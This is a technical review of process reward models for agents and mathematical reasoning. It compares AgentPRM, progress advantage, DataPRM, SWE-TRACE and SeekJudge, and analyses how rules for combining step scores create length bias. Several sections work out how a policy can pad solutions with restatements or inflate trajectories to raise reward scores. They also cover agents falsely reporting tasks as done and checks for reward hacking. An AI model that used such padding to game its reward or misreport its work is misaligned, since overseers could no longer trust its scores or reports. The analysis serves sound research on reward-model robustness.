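| TextCraft | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| GSM8K | 72.9 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

The agent test sets have only 90 to 100 tasks each, so AgentPRM's lead on BabyAI means little, but its leads on WebShop and TextCraft are large. Xi and colleagues report that AgentPRM is more than eight times as compute-efficient as the other two models in best-of-N selection. Performance fell when they removed the progress term.

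AgentPRM also did better than a PRM with Monte Carlo labels, which reached 70.5 on WebShop and needed 1.9 times as many sampled tokens. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Monte Carlo labelling, because Xi and colleagues ran 16 completions from each step and labelled the step "yes" if any of them succeeded, instead of using the fraction that succeeded. After the wrong bottle in the example, where the chance of success is 0.35, the label would be "yes" 99.9% of the time.

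### Step scores without a reward model

AgentPRM still needs many trajectories from the environment and a reliable outcome for each. Oh and colleagues need neither because they don't train a reward model. They use two versions of a language model that a developer often already has, the policy after reinforcement learning and the reference model from which that training started.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. The best possible policy under this penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each action by a factor that depends on the action's advantage $A^*$:

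$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{A^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta\left[\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\right].$$

An action that training has made twice as likely therefore has an advantage of $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. Oh and colleagues call this quantity the progress advantage. They argue that it also applies approximately to training methods that limit the size of each update without an explicit penalty.

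This is the log ratio that an implicit PRM uses as its step reward. When the customer is unpredictable, the ratios no longer add up to the reward of the whole trajectory, because that reward depends partly on luck. But Oh and colleagues prove that the ratio still equals the advantage. A useless answer from the customer doesn't lower the score of a sensible question from the agent, since $A^*$ averages over the answers the customer might have given.

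The proof assumes a perfectly optimised policy and the true reference model. Companies seldom release checkpoints from the middle of training, so Oh and colleagues mostly used the public base model instead. To measure the effect of this substitution, they trained a small model themselves on two puzzle games and used the progress advantage to pick one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, where moves always go as intended, choosing with the true reference found a successful attempt on every puzzle, while choosing with the base model beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, both references helped about equally, but the results were far below the best possible choice.

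On larger tasks they chose one of 8 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. The benchmarks were BFCLv4-MT (tool calls over several turns), WebShop, AgentDojo (general tasks with tools) and τ²-Airline (customer service). ThinkPRM-14B is a generative PRM trained on reasoning. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Benchmark | Single greedy attempt | Average of the 8 | ThinkPRM-14B's choice | Progress advantage's choice | Any of the 8 |
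|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4-MT | 42.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| WebShop | 21.0 | 26.4 | 33.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| AgentDojo | 94.8 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| τ²-Airline | 60.0 | 64.8 | 58.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |

The progress advantage beat ThinkPRM on all four benchmarks. On BFCLv4-MT and AgentDojo, however, using it to choose among eight attempts did no better than making one greedy attempt, in which the model always picks its most likely token. Oh and colleagues also chose the rule for combining token scores separately for each task. This inflates the results, although they report that a single fixed rule still beat the other methods.

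They also used the score to predict whether a customer-service agent had succeeded. On the airline tasks, it ranked a random success above a random failure 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the policy. On the retail tasks, it did so 66% to 72% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as a judge, did better for three of the four policies.

### Useful mistakes and silent errors

A data analysis agent writes code, runs it on files and reads the output. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* that PRMs trained on mathematics misjudge this work in two opposite ways.

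An agent that has never seen a file may guess the name of a column and get an error message. It learns from the message what the file contains, and its next attempt often works. Qiu and colleagues collected such failed steps from trajectories that ended with the right answer, and existing PRMs often gave them low scores. A search that follows these scores will drop the trajectory just before the agent recovers.

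A PRM can also make the opposite mistake and accept code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around proposed roads and saved the map. The zone was missing from the saved map, but the PRM marked the step correct.

DataPRM, their own generative PRM, can run code to check. It receives the trajectory so far and the latest step, which consists of the agent's reasoning, its code and the output. It may then inspect the data over several rounds and put questions about documents or images to other models. At the end it gives a reason and one of three scores:

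- 1 for a sound step that advances the solution;
- 0.5 for a minor error that produces useful feedback;
- 0 for an error from which the agent can't recover.

DataPRM's input also includes its own earlier verdicts. Qiu and colleagues added them to keep the scores consistent, but an early misjudgement could then affect later scores.

The training set has more than 7,000 examples. A large model wrote four solutions to each question, and Qiu and colleagues kept the four solutions only if their answers were not all the same. Other models labelled the steps with guidance from human experts, and the labels were right in 86 of 100 spot checks.

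The main test was DABStep, a benchmark of multi-step data analysis. When the 4-billion-parameter DataPRM chose among 16 candidates, 40.9% of the answers were correct, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote and 39.8% when the 235-billion-parameter policy judged its own work. Several older PRMs did worse with more candidates. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, for example, fell from 29.6% with 4 candidates to 24.0% with 16.

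The evidence for the individual parts of the design is weaker, since each adds about one point. A version that reasoned about the step without running code reached 38.9%. Letting it run code on the actual data over several rounds raised this to 39.8%, and adding the middle score of 0.5 raised it to 40.9%. Checking also uses about three times as many tokens as GenPRM, a generative PRM that does not interact with the data (about 21,500 per sample, compared with 7,100).

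### What a longer trajectory earns

A reward based only on the outcome is the same whether an agent succeeds in 20 actions or 200. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-TRACE* that this risks "trajectory inflation". Their agents repair bugs in software repositories, which can take hundreds of actions. If the reward depends only on the final tests, training does not discourage repeated file reads, speculative edits or rerunning tests when nothing has changed.

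SWE-TRACE uses a separate model to write a rubric for each bug. The criteria can cover which files and functions the agent should change, what kind of edit to expect, whether the agent avoids pointless checks, and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps. The score is $s = \sum_k w_k q_k$, where $q_k$ is how well the trajectory meets criterion $k$, from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight.

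Han and colleagues call their evaluator a PRM, but during training it gives one score to the finished trajectory instead of scoring each step. This makes it an ORM that takes the process into account. It learned from pairs of trajectories in which either only one passed the tests or a judge model preferred one by the rubric.

The reward combines this score with the test result so that style can never outweigh success. With a constant $c$ between ½ and 1,

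$$R = \begin{cases} (1-c)\,s & \text{if the tests fail,} \\ c + (1-c)\,s & \text{if they pass.} \end{cases}$$

If $c$ is 0.7, a tidy failure with a rubric score of 0.9 gets 0.27, and a rambling success with a rubric score of 0.1 gets 0.73. Length can therefore change the ranking among successes or among failures, but a short failure never scores higher than a long success.

Han and colleagues compared this reward with one based only on the tests, using the 500 real bugs of SWE-bench Verified. With this reward, the 30-billion-parameter agent solved 63.5% of the bugs instead of 61.1%, a gain of 12 bugs, and the 4-billion-parameter agent solved 38.9% instead of 36.2%. Both used about 10% fewer tokens per bug. Because the comparison switches the whole rubric on or off, we can't tell how much of the saving came from the step limit. The limit is a deliberate preference for efficiency, so it isn't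 a bias as long as it is set sensibly. But if a bug truly needs more steps than the rubric allows, the agent would lose reward for length alone.

The same evaluator does work as a PRM when the trained agent is in use. The agent proposes several next actions, the evaluator scores the unfinished trajectory with each one added, and the agent takes only the action with the highest score. This raised the larger agent's success rate from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts and choosing among them reached 69.9% and took 64 minutes per bug instead of 37.

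Developers who score every step have to decide how to combine the scores. In best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, AgentPRM scores the whole trajectory by its last action alone, so extra actions earn nothing directly. It therefore serves as an outcome reward model in those two uses, and only a search uses its intermediate scores. The progress advantage is first computed for each token, and Oh and colleagues note that averaging these values instead of adding them keeps trajectories from scoring higher just because they are long. Qiu and colleagues trained with a reward that was half the outcome and half the average step score.

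In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for averaging. SeekJudge evaluates agents that operate a computer through screenshots. It first condenses the trajectory into a text timeline, then looks up individual screenshots when it needs more evidence. It then puts each step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score.

| Class | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes a part of the task | +0.15 |
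| Correct decision | Picks the right option where matching the text isn't enough | +0.10 |
| Error correction | Reverses an earlier wrong action | +0.05 |
| Neutral | Belongs to the right route and fits no other class | 0 |
| Off path | A detour or part of a wrong strategy | −0.05 |
| Missed correction | Carries on despite a visible sign of trouble | −0.05 |
| Meaningless | Repeats an action whose result is already known | −0.05 |
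| Wrong action | Causes a wrong result, now or in a later step | −0.15 |
| False claim | Reports an unfinished task as done | −0.15 |

For a trajectory of $N$ steps with step scores $S_k$, the reward is

$$R = S^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k.$$

$S^{\text{traj}}$ is a score for the whole trajectory, based on five ratings. One of them is for redundant steps, so length can also affect the reward through this score.

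The bottle purchase would probably count as neutral, off path, error correction, neutral and milestone. These scores add up to 0.15 and average 0.03, and the step term is 0.06. An agent that opened the right bottle at once would need three actions, with the same total of 0.15 but a step term of 0.10. A plain sum would score the two agents the same. It would also give an agent with ten "correct decisions" twice the bonus of one with five, whether or not the task called for ten. Averaging removes that incentive, but the reward still depends on the number of steps because neutral steps dilute both bonuses and penalties. If the other steps are neutral, a false claim lowers the step term by 0.10 in a trajectory of 3 actions but by only 0.02 in one of 15.

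Wan and colleagues trained two policies with this reward in each of three desktop settings: the Chrome browser, the Impress presentation program and the operating system. They then used hand-written rules to check the results on new tasks. Success rates averaged 3.3 percentage points higher (standard error 1.15) than after training on the rules themselves. In a separate test with one policy on Impress, adding the step term to the trajectory score raised success from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs typically differed by about 2 points, so a single comparison like this is suggestive at best.

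They also tried basing the additional reward on each step's own score instead of sharing one reward across the whole trajectory. Success changed by −10.0 to +10.3 points across the six combinations of policy and setting, with no consistent gain. This may be because the step labels are unreliable. On Wan and colleagues' own benchmark, SeekJudge's F1 for finding erroneous steps was only 38.0.

To look for reward hacking, Wan and colleagues compared SeekJudge's verdicts with those of the rules during training. The share of attempts that SeekJudge accepted rose by 13.7 points, while the share that the rules accepted rose by 9.5, a gap of 4.2 points. For CUAJudge, another judge model, the gap was 25.0 points. This check doesn't separate length from other sources of undeserved reward. The team reports no training run with summed step scores, and it capped each training attempt at 15 actions, which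 left the policy little room to gain from extra steps under either scoring rule.

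## What the arithmetic of combining step scores predicts

The aggregation rule that combines a PRM's step scores into one number can introduce a length bias regardless of what the PRM has learned, and arithmetic can predict much of that bias.

Suppose a solution has four steps, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The policy then adds two lines at the end that restate earlier results, and each scores 0.95. The reasoning hasn't changed, so a total score without step-count bias wouldn't change either. The table shows the effect on the total score under five common rules, for a solution with $k$ steps and step scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$.

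| Rule | Formula | Four steps | With two restatements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$ | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Sum | $\sum_i r_i$ | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Product | $\prod_i r_i$ | 0.389 | 0.351 |
| Last step | $r_k$ | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The same padding raises the score under three of the rules, lowers it under one and leaves it unchanged under one. Developers use all five. *TrajSelector* (2025) takes the mean, and *VersaPRM* (2025) considers the minimum, the mean and the last step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which compares several PRMs, multiplies the step scores of those trained as yes-or-no classifiers and takes the minimum for those with other numerical scores. For agents, Qiu and colleagues call the sum and the mean typical.

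### What the step scores have to mean

Lightman and colleagues multiplied step scores because they wanted the probability that every step is correct. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, spell out the assumption behind this. If $r_i$ is the probability that step $i$ is correct given that all the earlier steps are, then by the chain rule of probability

$$P(\text{all steps correct}) = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k.$$

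A PRM that estimated these probabilities perfectly would have no step-count bias under the product. An accurate restatement of a correct result can't be wrong, so it would score 1 and leave the product unchanged. Splitting a step wouldn't change the product either, since a step that scores 0.98 could become two lines that score about 0.99 each. The product falls in the table only because the restatements score 0.95 instead of 1.

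Scores from a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels instead estimate the chance that the solution will end with the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue against multiplying these scores. The last score already takes the whole solution into account. If the chance of success is 0.9 after each of ten steps, the solution's chance of success is 0.9, but the product is 0.35. In their best-of-N experiments, the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on labels from humans or a judge model.

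*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found that using only the last step's score worked best for a PRM trained on the fraction of successful completions. A PRM used this way works much like an ORM, but it still did better than one. The paper's explanation is that training on every step may help the model learn, even if the intermediate scores aren't used afterwards.

### Padding under the mean and the sum

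Shihab and colleagues derive the effect of padding on the mean in *EST-PRM*. If the $k$ original steps have an average score of $\bar r$, their scores add up to $k\bar r$. Now insert $m$ restatements with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$. The new total is $k\bar r + m\bar r_{\text{ins}}$, divided among $k+m$ steps, so the mean changes by

$$\frac{k\bar r + m\bar r_{\text{ins}}}{k+m} - \bar r = \frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r\right).$$

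In the example this is 2/6 × (0.95 − 0.80), or 0.05.

Padding therefore raises the mean only if the added lines score higher than the solution's previous average. For example, adding two restatements that each score 0.95 to a four-step solution that averages 0.98 would lower the mean to 0.97.

This means padding raises the mean most for bad solutions. The baker solution, with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.04, has a mean of 0.51. If the policy repeats "45 rolls are left" after step 2, where it is true, and each repetition scores 0.95, two repetitions raise the mean to 0.66. Eight raise it to just over 0.80, the mean of the unpadded solution in the table, because the two wrong steps now contribute only two of the twelve scores.

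Padding can't raise the mean above the average score of the added lines, however many the policy adds. It also raises the mean less when the solution is long. The two restatements that add 0.05 to a four-step solution's mean would add only 0.007 to that of a forty-step solution with the same original average.

The theorem assumes that the original steps keep their scores. That is safe when the new lines come at the end and the PRM reads from left to right, because nothing after a step can then affect its score. (A generative PRM that reads the whole solution before it judges the first step is an exception.) But Shihab and colleagues place their restatements between the original steps, and their own definition of a step score lets it depend on all the earlier text. If the scores of the original steps change by a total of $D$, the change in the mean becomes

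$$\frac{m\left(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r\right) + D}{k+m}.$$

Suppose the policy inserts the two restatements before step 3 and they score only 0.75, below the old average of 0.80. By the theorem, the mean should fall if the other scores stay the same. But if the restatements also make step 3 look better supported and raise its score from 0.6 to 0.8, the mean rises by 0.017.

When step scores are summed, any added line with a positive score raises the total, even if it scores below the solution's average. A flawless four-step solution with 0.98 for every step has a sum of 3.92. The baker solution has a sum of 2.04, but repeating two lines at 0.95 each raises it to 3.94, above the flawless solution. The incentive to pad is strongest when the sum is used as a training reward.

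The problem with the sum disappears if a useless step scores zero. With a PRM that measures progress, the step scores are changes in the chance of success $V_i$, and all the intermediate values cancel:

$$(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_k - V_{k-1}) = V_k - V_0.$$

A repetition that doesn't change the chance of success adds nothing to this sum, however often the policy writes it.

### How the product penalises long solutions

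A probability is at most 1, so an extra factor can never raise the product. Lightman and colleagues called the resulting bias against longer solutions slight, but it grows quickly with the number of steps. If each step of a correct solution scores 0.98, the product is 0.92 after 4 steps, 0.82 after 10 and 0.36 after 50. A four-step solution with three scores of 0.98 and one of 0.40 has a product of 0.38, so it would rank above the correct 50-step solution.

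Low products for long solutions can be accurate. If 2% of the steps that score 0.98 are wrong when every earlier step is right, a solution with 50 steps that each score 0.98 has a 36% chance of containing no error. The penalty is a bias if the PRM seldom scores even plainly correct steps above 0.98, because many long solutions with a product of 0.36 would then be flawless.

*Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024) suggests that the penalty can help to avoid redundant solutions. But the product penalises necessary steps as well as redundant ones. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, shows that deleting a step with score $r$ divides the product by $r$. If the policy leaves out step 3 of the example, which scores 0.6, the product rises from 0.389 to 0.648, whether or not the argument needs that step. To cancel the gain, the PRM would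 have to respond to the missing step by lowering its score for the final step from 0.90 to 0.54.

The product also doesn't penalize empty steps that score 1. Fadeeva and colleagues give an abridged example of a search that kept the partial solutions with the highest product, using scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. On a problem about prime numbers in a sequence, the search settled on a solution that wrote out one formula after another without getting any closer to the answer. Its first step scored 0.999, and all the later steps shown scored 1.000. A different method found a correct solution whose four steps scored between 0.90 and 0.99, for a product of only 0.79.

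The same problem arose earlier in machine translation. The log-probability of a translation is a sum of negative numbers, one for each word, so longer translations tend to score lower. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a simple remedy, dividing the log-probability by the sentence length. The equivalent for a PRM is the geometric mean of the $k$ step scores, which is the $k$-th root of their product. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses it to rank solutions to problems with images.

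The geometric mean removes the product's automatic penalty but lets padding raise the score again, from 0.79 to 0.84 in the example. The step-inflation theorem also applies here, with logarithms replacing the scores, so padding raises the geometric mean whenever the added steps have a higher geometric mean than the original ones.

Zheng also describes compromises that divide the sum of the logarithms by $k^\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 0 ranks solutions as the product does, and an $\alpha$ of 1 ranks them as the geometric mean does. In the example, an $\alpha$ of about 0.25 makes the two restatements neutral. But if the old and new steps all had the same score below 1, only an $\alpha$ of 1 would make them neutral, so no single exponent can remove the effect of padding from every solution.

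### When the minimum can rise

Padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its minimum score if the original scores stay fixed. The new minimum is the smaller of the original minimum and the lowest added score.

Long correct solutions are at a disadvantage here too, because every step is another chance for the PRM to make a mistake. Suppose a PRM wrongly scores 2% of correct steps below 0.5, and its mistakes are independent. Then 18% of correct 10-step solutions and 64% of correct 50-step solutions will have a minimum score below 0.5.

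In practice the minimum can rise, because each step's score depends on the text before it. If the two restatements come before step 3 and spell out a fact that it uses, the PRM's score for that step may rise from 0.60 to 0.75, raising the minimum. *SPRM* (2026) describes a related effect, in which a useful step gets too little credit because it follows an incorrect one. Splitting the lowest-scoring step can also raise the minimum, because it replaces the low score. If step 3 became two lines that scored 0.8 each, the minimum would be 0.8.

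The last-step rule uses only the final line's score, so the number of steps has no direct effect, and adding one restatement at the end can change the solution's score as much as adding ten. In the baker solution, a closing line such as "So the baker takes in 18 dollars" would replace the final score of 0.04 with a new one. A high score for that line would be justified if the PRM estimates the chance of a right answer, because 18 dollars is correct, but it would hide both errors if the PRM is meant to judge the reasoning.

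With some PRMs, the minimum step score is often the last step's score. Zhang and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd and three other PRMs gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of one policy's solutions.

### How much the rule matters on ordinary solutions

The choice of rule often makes little difference to accuracy on solutions that nobody has padded or cut. Switching from the product to the minimum lowered the success rate of Lightman and colleagues' PRM only from 78.2% to 77.6%. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, using the last step's score was only marginally better than using the product.

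Fadeeva and colleagues found somewhat larger differences when they used the scores of complete solutions to weight votes for the final answer. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy was 61.1% with the minimum step score, 59.4% with the product and 56.9% with the mean, but the minimum's lead over the product came entirely from one set of 100 logic puzzles.

Two rules for combining step scores can have similar accuracy but select different solutions to many problems. Zheng used a Qwen PRM to select from 32 solutions to each problem, once with the product of the step scores and once with their geometric mean. On 500 GSM8K problems, both rules gave 447 right answers, but they selected different solutions to 121 problems. On 500 MATH problems, the product gave 372 right answers and the geometric mean 369, with different selections on 216 problems. Often both of the differing solutions had the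 right answer.

The product and the geometric mean differed more clearly when Zheng removed a step from a copy of one candidate and replaced another candidate with that copy. Across seven reward models and two benchmarks, this changed the product's choice more often than the geometric mean's in all 14 combinations, by 9.6 percentage points on average. When Zheng excluded cases in which the replaced candidate had previously won, the difference for the Qwen PRM was only one or two points, which could be due to chance.

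### Noise that leaves the average unchanged

Editing a solution's form can make scores less useful without raising them on average. For example, reordering steps where the logic allows it might raise some solutions' scores and lower others'. Shihab and colleagues' second theorem covers this case. Let $S$ be a solution's original score, with standard deviation $\sigma_S$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. The edit adds noise $\eta$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_\eta$, so the new score is $S' = S + \eta$. The theorem assumes that the noise is uncorrelated with both $S$ and $Y$.

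The correlation $\rho$ between score and correctness is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The noise doesn't affect the covariance, because

$$\text{Cov}(S + \eta, Y) = \text{Cov}(S, Y) + \text{Cov}(\eta, Y) = \text{Cov}(S, Y).$$

But it does spread the scores out, increasing their variance from $\sigma_S^2$ to $\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\eta^2$. If $\sigma_{S'}$ is the new standard deviation, the square root of this sum, the correlation after the edit is

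$$\rho_{\text{after}} = \rho_{\text{before}} \times \frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_{S'}}.$$

Suppose the original scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.40 with correctness. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 raises the standard deviation of the scores to $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.0225}$, or 0.25. The correlation falls to 0.40 × 0.20/0.25, or 0.32. A test based only on whether average scores rise would miss this drop in correlation.

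Padding doesn't always weaken the correlation between a candidate's score and its correctness. Suppose every candidate has four steps, followed by two added restatements that each score 0.95. If step scores are averaged, each candidate's new score is two thirds of its old one plus 0.317. The scores move closer together, but their order and their correlation with correctness stay the same. The correlation can fall when only some candidates are padded, when candidates differ in length, or when the added lines get different scores for reasons unrelated to correctness. If the added lines score higher in correct solutions than in wrong ones, padding can strengthen the correlation.

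### The score of an added line

All of these calculations depend on a score for the added text, which can't be derived from arithmetic. If each restatement in the first example scored 0.70 instead of 0.95, adding them would lower the mean from 0.80 to 0.77, the product from 0.389 to 0.191 and the last step's score from 0.90 to 0.70. The sum would still rise, to 4.6.

Either result is plausible, depending on what the PRM learned in training. Fadeeva and colleagues note that a step that only restates the problem can get a high score because nothing in it is wrong. A PRM that measures progress should give the same step a score near zero. Trained PRMs may not follow either pattern consistently, and the restatement may also change the scores they give to later steps.

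Tests on trained PRMs can measure these scores, but the results apply only to the aggregation rule used. Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores for all five PRMs they tested, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, multiply the step scores instead, so padding that raises a solution's score under the mean may lower it under the product.

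## Controlled edits: does the score change when only length or order changes?

Researchers edit finished solutions to find out how a trained PRM scores text that adds length but no reasoning. They change a solution's wording, length or order without changing whether it is correct, then run the PRM on both versions. A difference in score can't be due to correctness.

In the baker problem, making step 2 wordier tests for step-length bias, and adding a line that repeats step 2's result tests for step-count bias. The baker's steps can't be reordered because each uses the previous result, so a test of order needs a solution with independent steps, such as one that adds 2 × 3 to 5 − 1, where either number can be computed first.

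A controlled edit should change only the length or order of the steps, which is hard to guarantee. A language model that expands a step may state a fact that the original left implicit, and a strict PRM could justifiably score the fuller version higher. Repeating the step word for word adds no such fact, but the repetition is odd and may itself affect the score. Researchers therefore have people check a sample of the edits, and some also insert neutral filler as a control.

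Results also depend on what the researchers measure. The average change in score can be close to zero because gains and losses cancel out. The share of solutions whose scores rise by at least a set margin captures the gains but not the losses. The correlation between score and correctness can fall while the average score stays the same. In best-of-N selection, only the ranking matters, so an edit that adds 0.001 can change which of two nearly tied candidates is selected.

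### Longer wording in the same number of steps

In *CoLD*, first released in July 2025, Zheng and colleagues report that longer wording raises a step's score. They started from solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, and GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. In one version, they repeated the text of each step once under the same step heading. In the other, they told the language model DeepSeek-V3 to expand each step slightly without changing the number of steps or correcting any mistakes. In a printed example, a step that computes √(0² + 3²) = 3 grows from about 11 words and symbols to about 20. In a manual check of 300 random pairs, 95.3% kept the original meaning.

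The main evidence is two plots of score against step length, one for the original steps and one for DeepSeek-V3's longer versions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that longer steps consistently get higher scores, but they don't say which PRM produced the scores or how much scores rose on average. The plots also don't link each step to its longer version, so readers can't count how many steps scored higher when lengthened. The experiment is evidence of a step-length bias in at least one PRM, but the size of that bias is unknown.

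*CoLD* also contains some indirect evidence about named PRMs. For each problem, Zheng and colleagues assembled 16 candidates, 8 original solutions and 8 lengthened ones. They then used each PRM to select the candidate whose lowest step score was highest. The table gives the average length of the selected solutions for two of the PRMs.

| Policy that wrote the solutions | MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | MATH500, Math-Shepherd | GSM-Plus, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | GSM-Plus, Math-Shepherd |
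|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 595.2 | 458.9 | 284.3 | 268.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 648.8 | 381.3 | 292.3 | 291.8 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 399.0 | 332.1 | 251.1 | 279.7 |

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose solutions that were 20% to 70% longer than those Math-Shepherd chose from the same candidates. On GSM-Plus, the difference was small, and neither PRM consistently chose longer solutions. This shows that the two PRMs differ, but not that either is biased, since the longer choices may be different solutions with more work in them. A better measure, which Zheng and colleagues don't report, would be how often a PRM ranks a lengthened solution above the original. Without a length bias, this should happen about half the time.

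*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and found that length had almost no effect on their scores. Its benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, pairs thousands of ProcessBench solutions with versions edited by GPT-4o. Four of the eight types of edit preserve correctness. The other four break the link between the solution and sound reasoning, for instance by changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution.

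Tiwari and colleagues used a different aggregation rule for each PRM. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is meant to find the first error, so they took its lowest step score. Skywork estimates the chance of success, so they took its score for the last step. The table gives the average change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness preserved** | | |
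| Different wording | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| New order within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| **Logic or context corrupted** | | |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption in the reasoning | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
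| No question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Adding words and removing words both lowered the scores slightly, by the same amount for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and by nearly the same amount for Skywork. Rewording had a similar effect. A PRM that favoured length would have raised its scores when words were added and lowered them when words were removed, so the small drops seem to come from editing in general and not from length.

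These drops may not even reflect a bias against edited text, because a score near the maximum has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose a solution scores 0.98, and an edit is equally likely to raise or lower the difference between the PRM's two logits by 1. The score then becomes 0.993 or 0.947. The average change is −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the same as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's figures for added words.

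GPT-4o both wrote these edits and checked that they preserved the logic. Tiwari and colleagues then inspected by hand only the pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5, and removed those with other problems. A faulty edit was therefore more likely to be removed if it had a large effect, which could make the PRMs look more stable than they are. But the vast majority of changes were below 0.1, so the removals probably had little effect on the averages.

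The corrupted solutions show that scores can barely change even when they should drop. Adding a false assumption to the reasoning lowered Skywork's score by only 0.15 on average, and removing the question lowered Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's by only 0.07. Tiwari and colleagues call this pattern a "fluency-logic dissociation", meaning that PRM scores stay stable when the style changes but also fail to reflect many logical errors. A 2025 version of *Reward Under Attack* had already contrasted PRMs, whose scores were stable when wording and length changed, with ordinary reward models, which have a known length preference.

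It is less certain which PRM misses which corruption, because the 2026 paper is inconsistent. Its text says that Skywork reliably penalises an unrelated question, with most falls around 0.8, and that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM largely fails to detect it. But in the table, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score fell further on average. Skywork's average change was −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so no more than 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. A caption also says that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM misses false assumptions, although they lowered its score by 0.78 on average. The length results are consistent, with changes close to zero in the text, plots and table.

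### Extra steps that restate earlier results

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab and colleagues changed the number of steps instead. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench, a test set for PRMs. The same model then inserted an error midway through half the solutions, in the same style as the rest. In a manual review of 200 corrupted solutions, 98% kept the original tone and format. After removing unusable and invalid cases, they had 4,687 solutions, which they labelled correct or incorrect by the final answer.

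They then inserted short recaps of what the solution had already established, an edit that requires only the solution's text and no access to the PRM. They tested five PRMs, averaging the step scores from each. For the recaps, the table shows how much the correlation between score and correctness fell, and the share of solutions whose scores rose by more than 10% of their original value. The last row is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language-model critic prompted to judge whole solutions.

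| Model | Correlation before | Fall after adding recaps | Scores raised by over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 38.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 22.4% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 11.8% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | 1.9% |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | Not reported |

The recaps weakened the correlation between score and correctness in four of the five PRMs, by 12% (Skywork) to 34% (Math-Shepherd). RLHFlow looks robust because its scores were so weakly correlated with correctness to begin with that the recaps could hardly make them worse.

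Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027, even though more than a fifth of its scores rose by over 10%. Averaging step scores can produce both results. Suppose two recaps are added to a three-step solution, as in Shihab and colleagues' printed example, and each recap scores 0.70. A solution that averaged 0.50 rises to 0.58, a gain of 16%, while one that averaged 0.90 falls to 0.82, because the recaps move each average towards 0.70. If the original steps kept their scores, an average fall of 0.027 at this ratio of recaps to steps would mean that the recaps scored about 0.07 less than the original steps.

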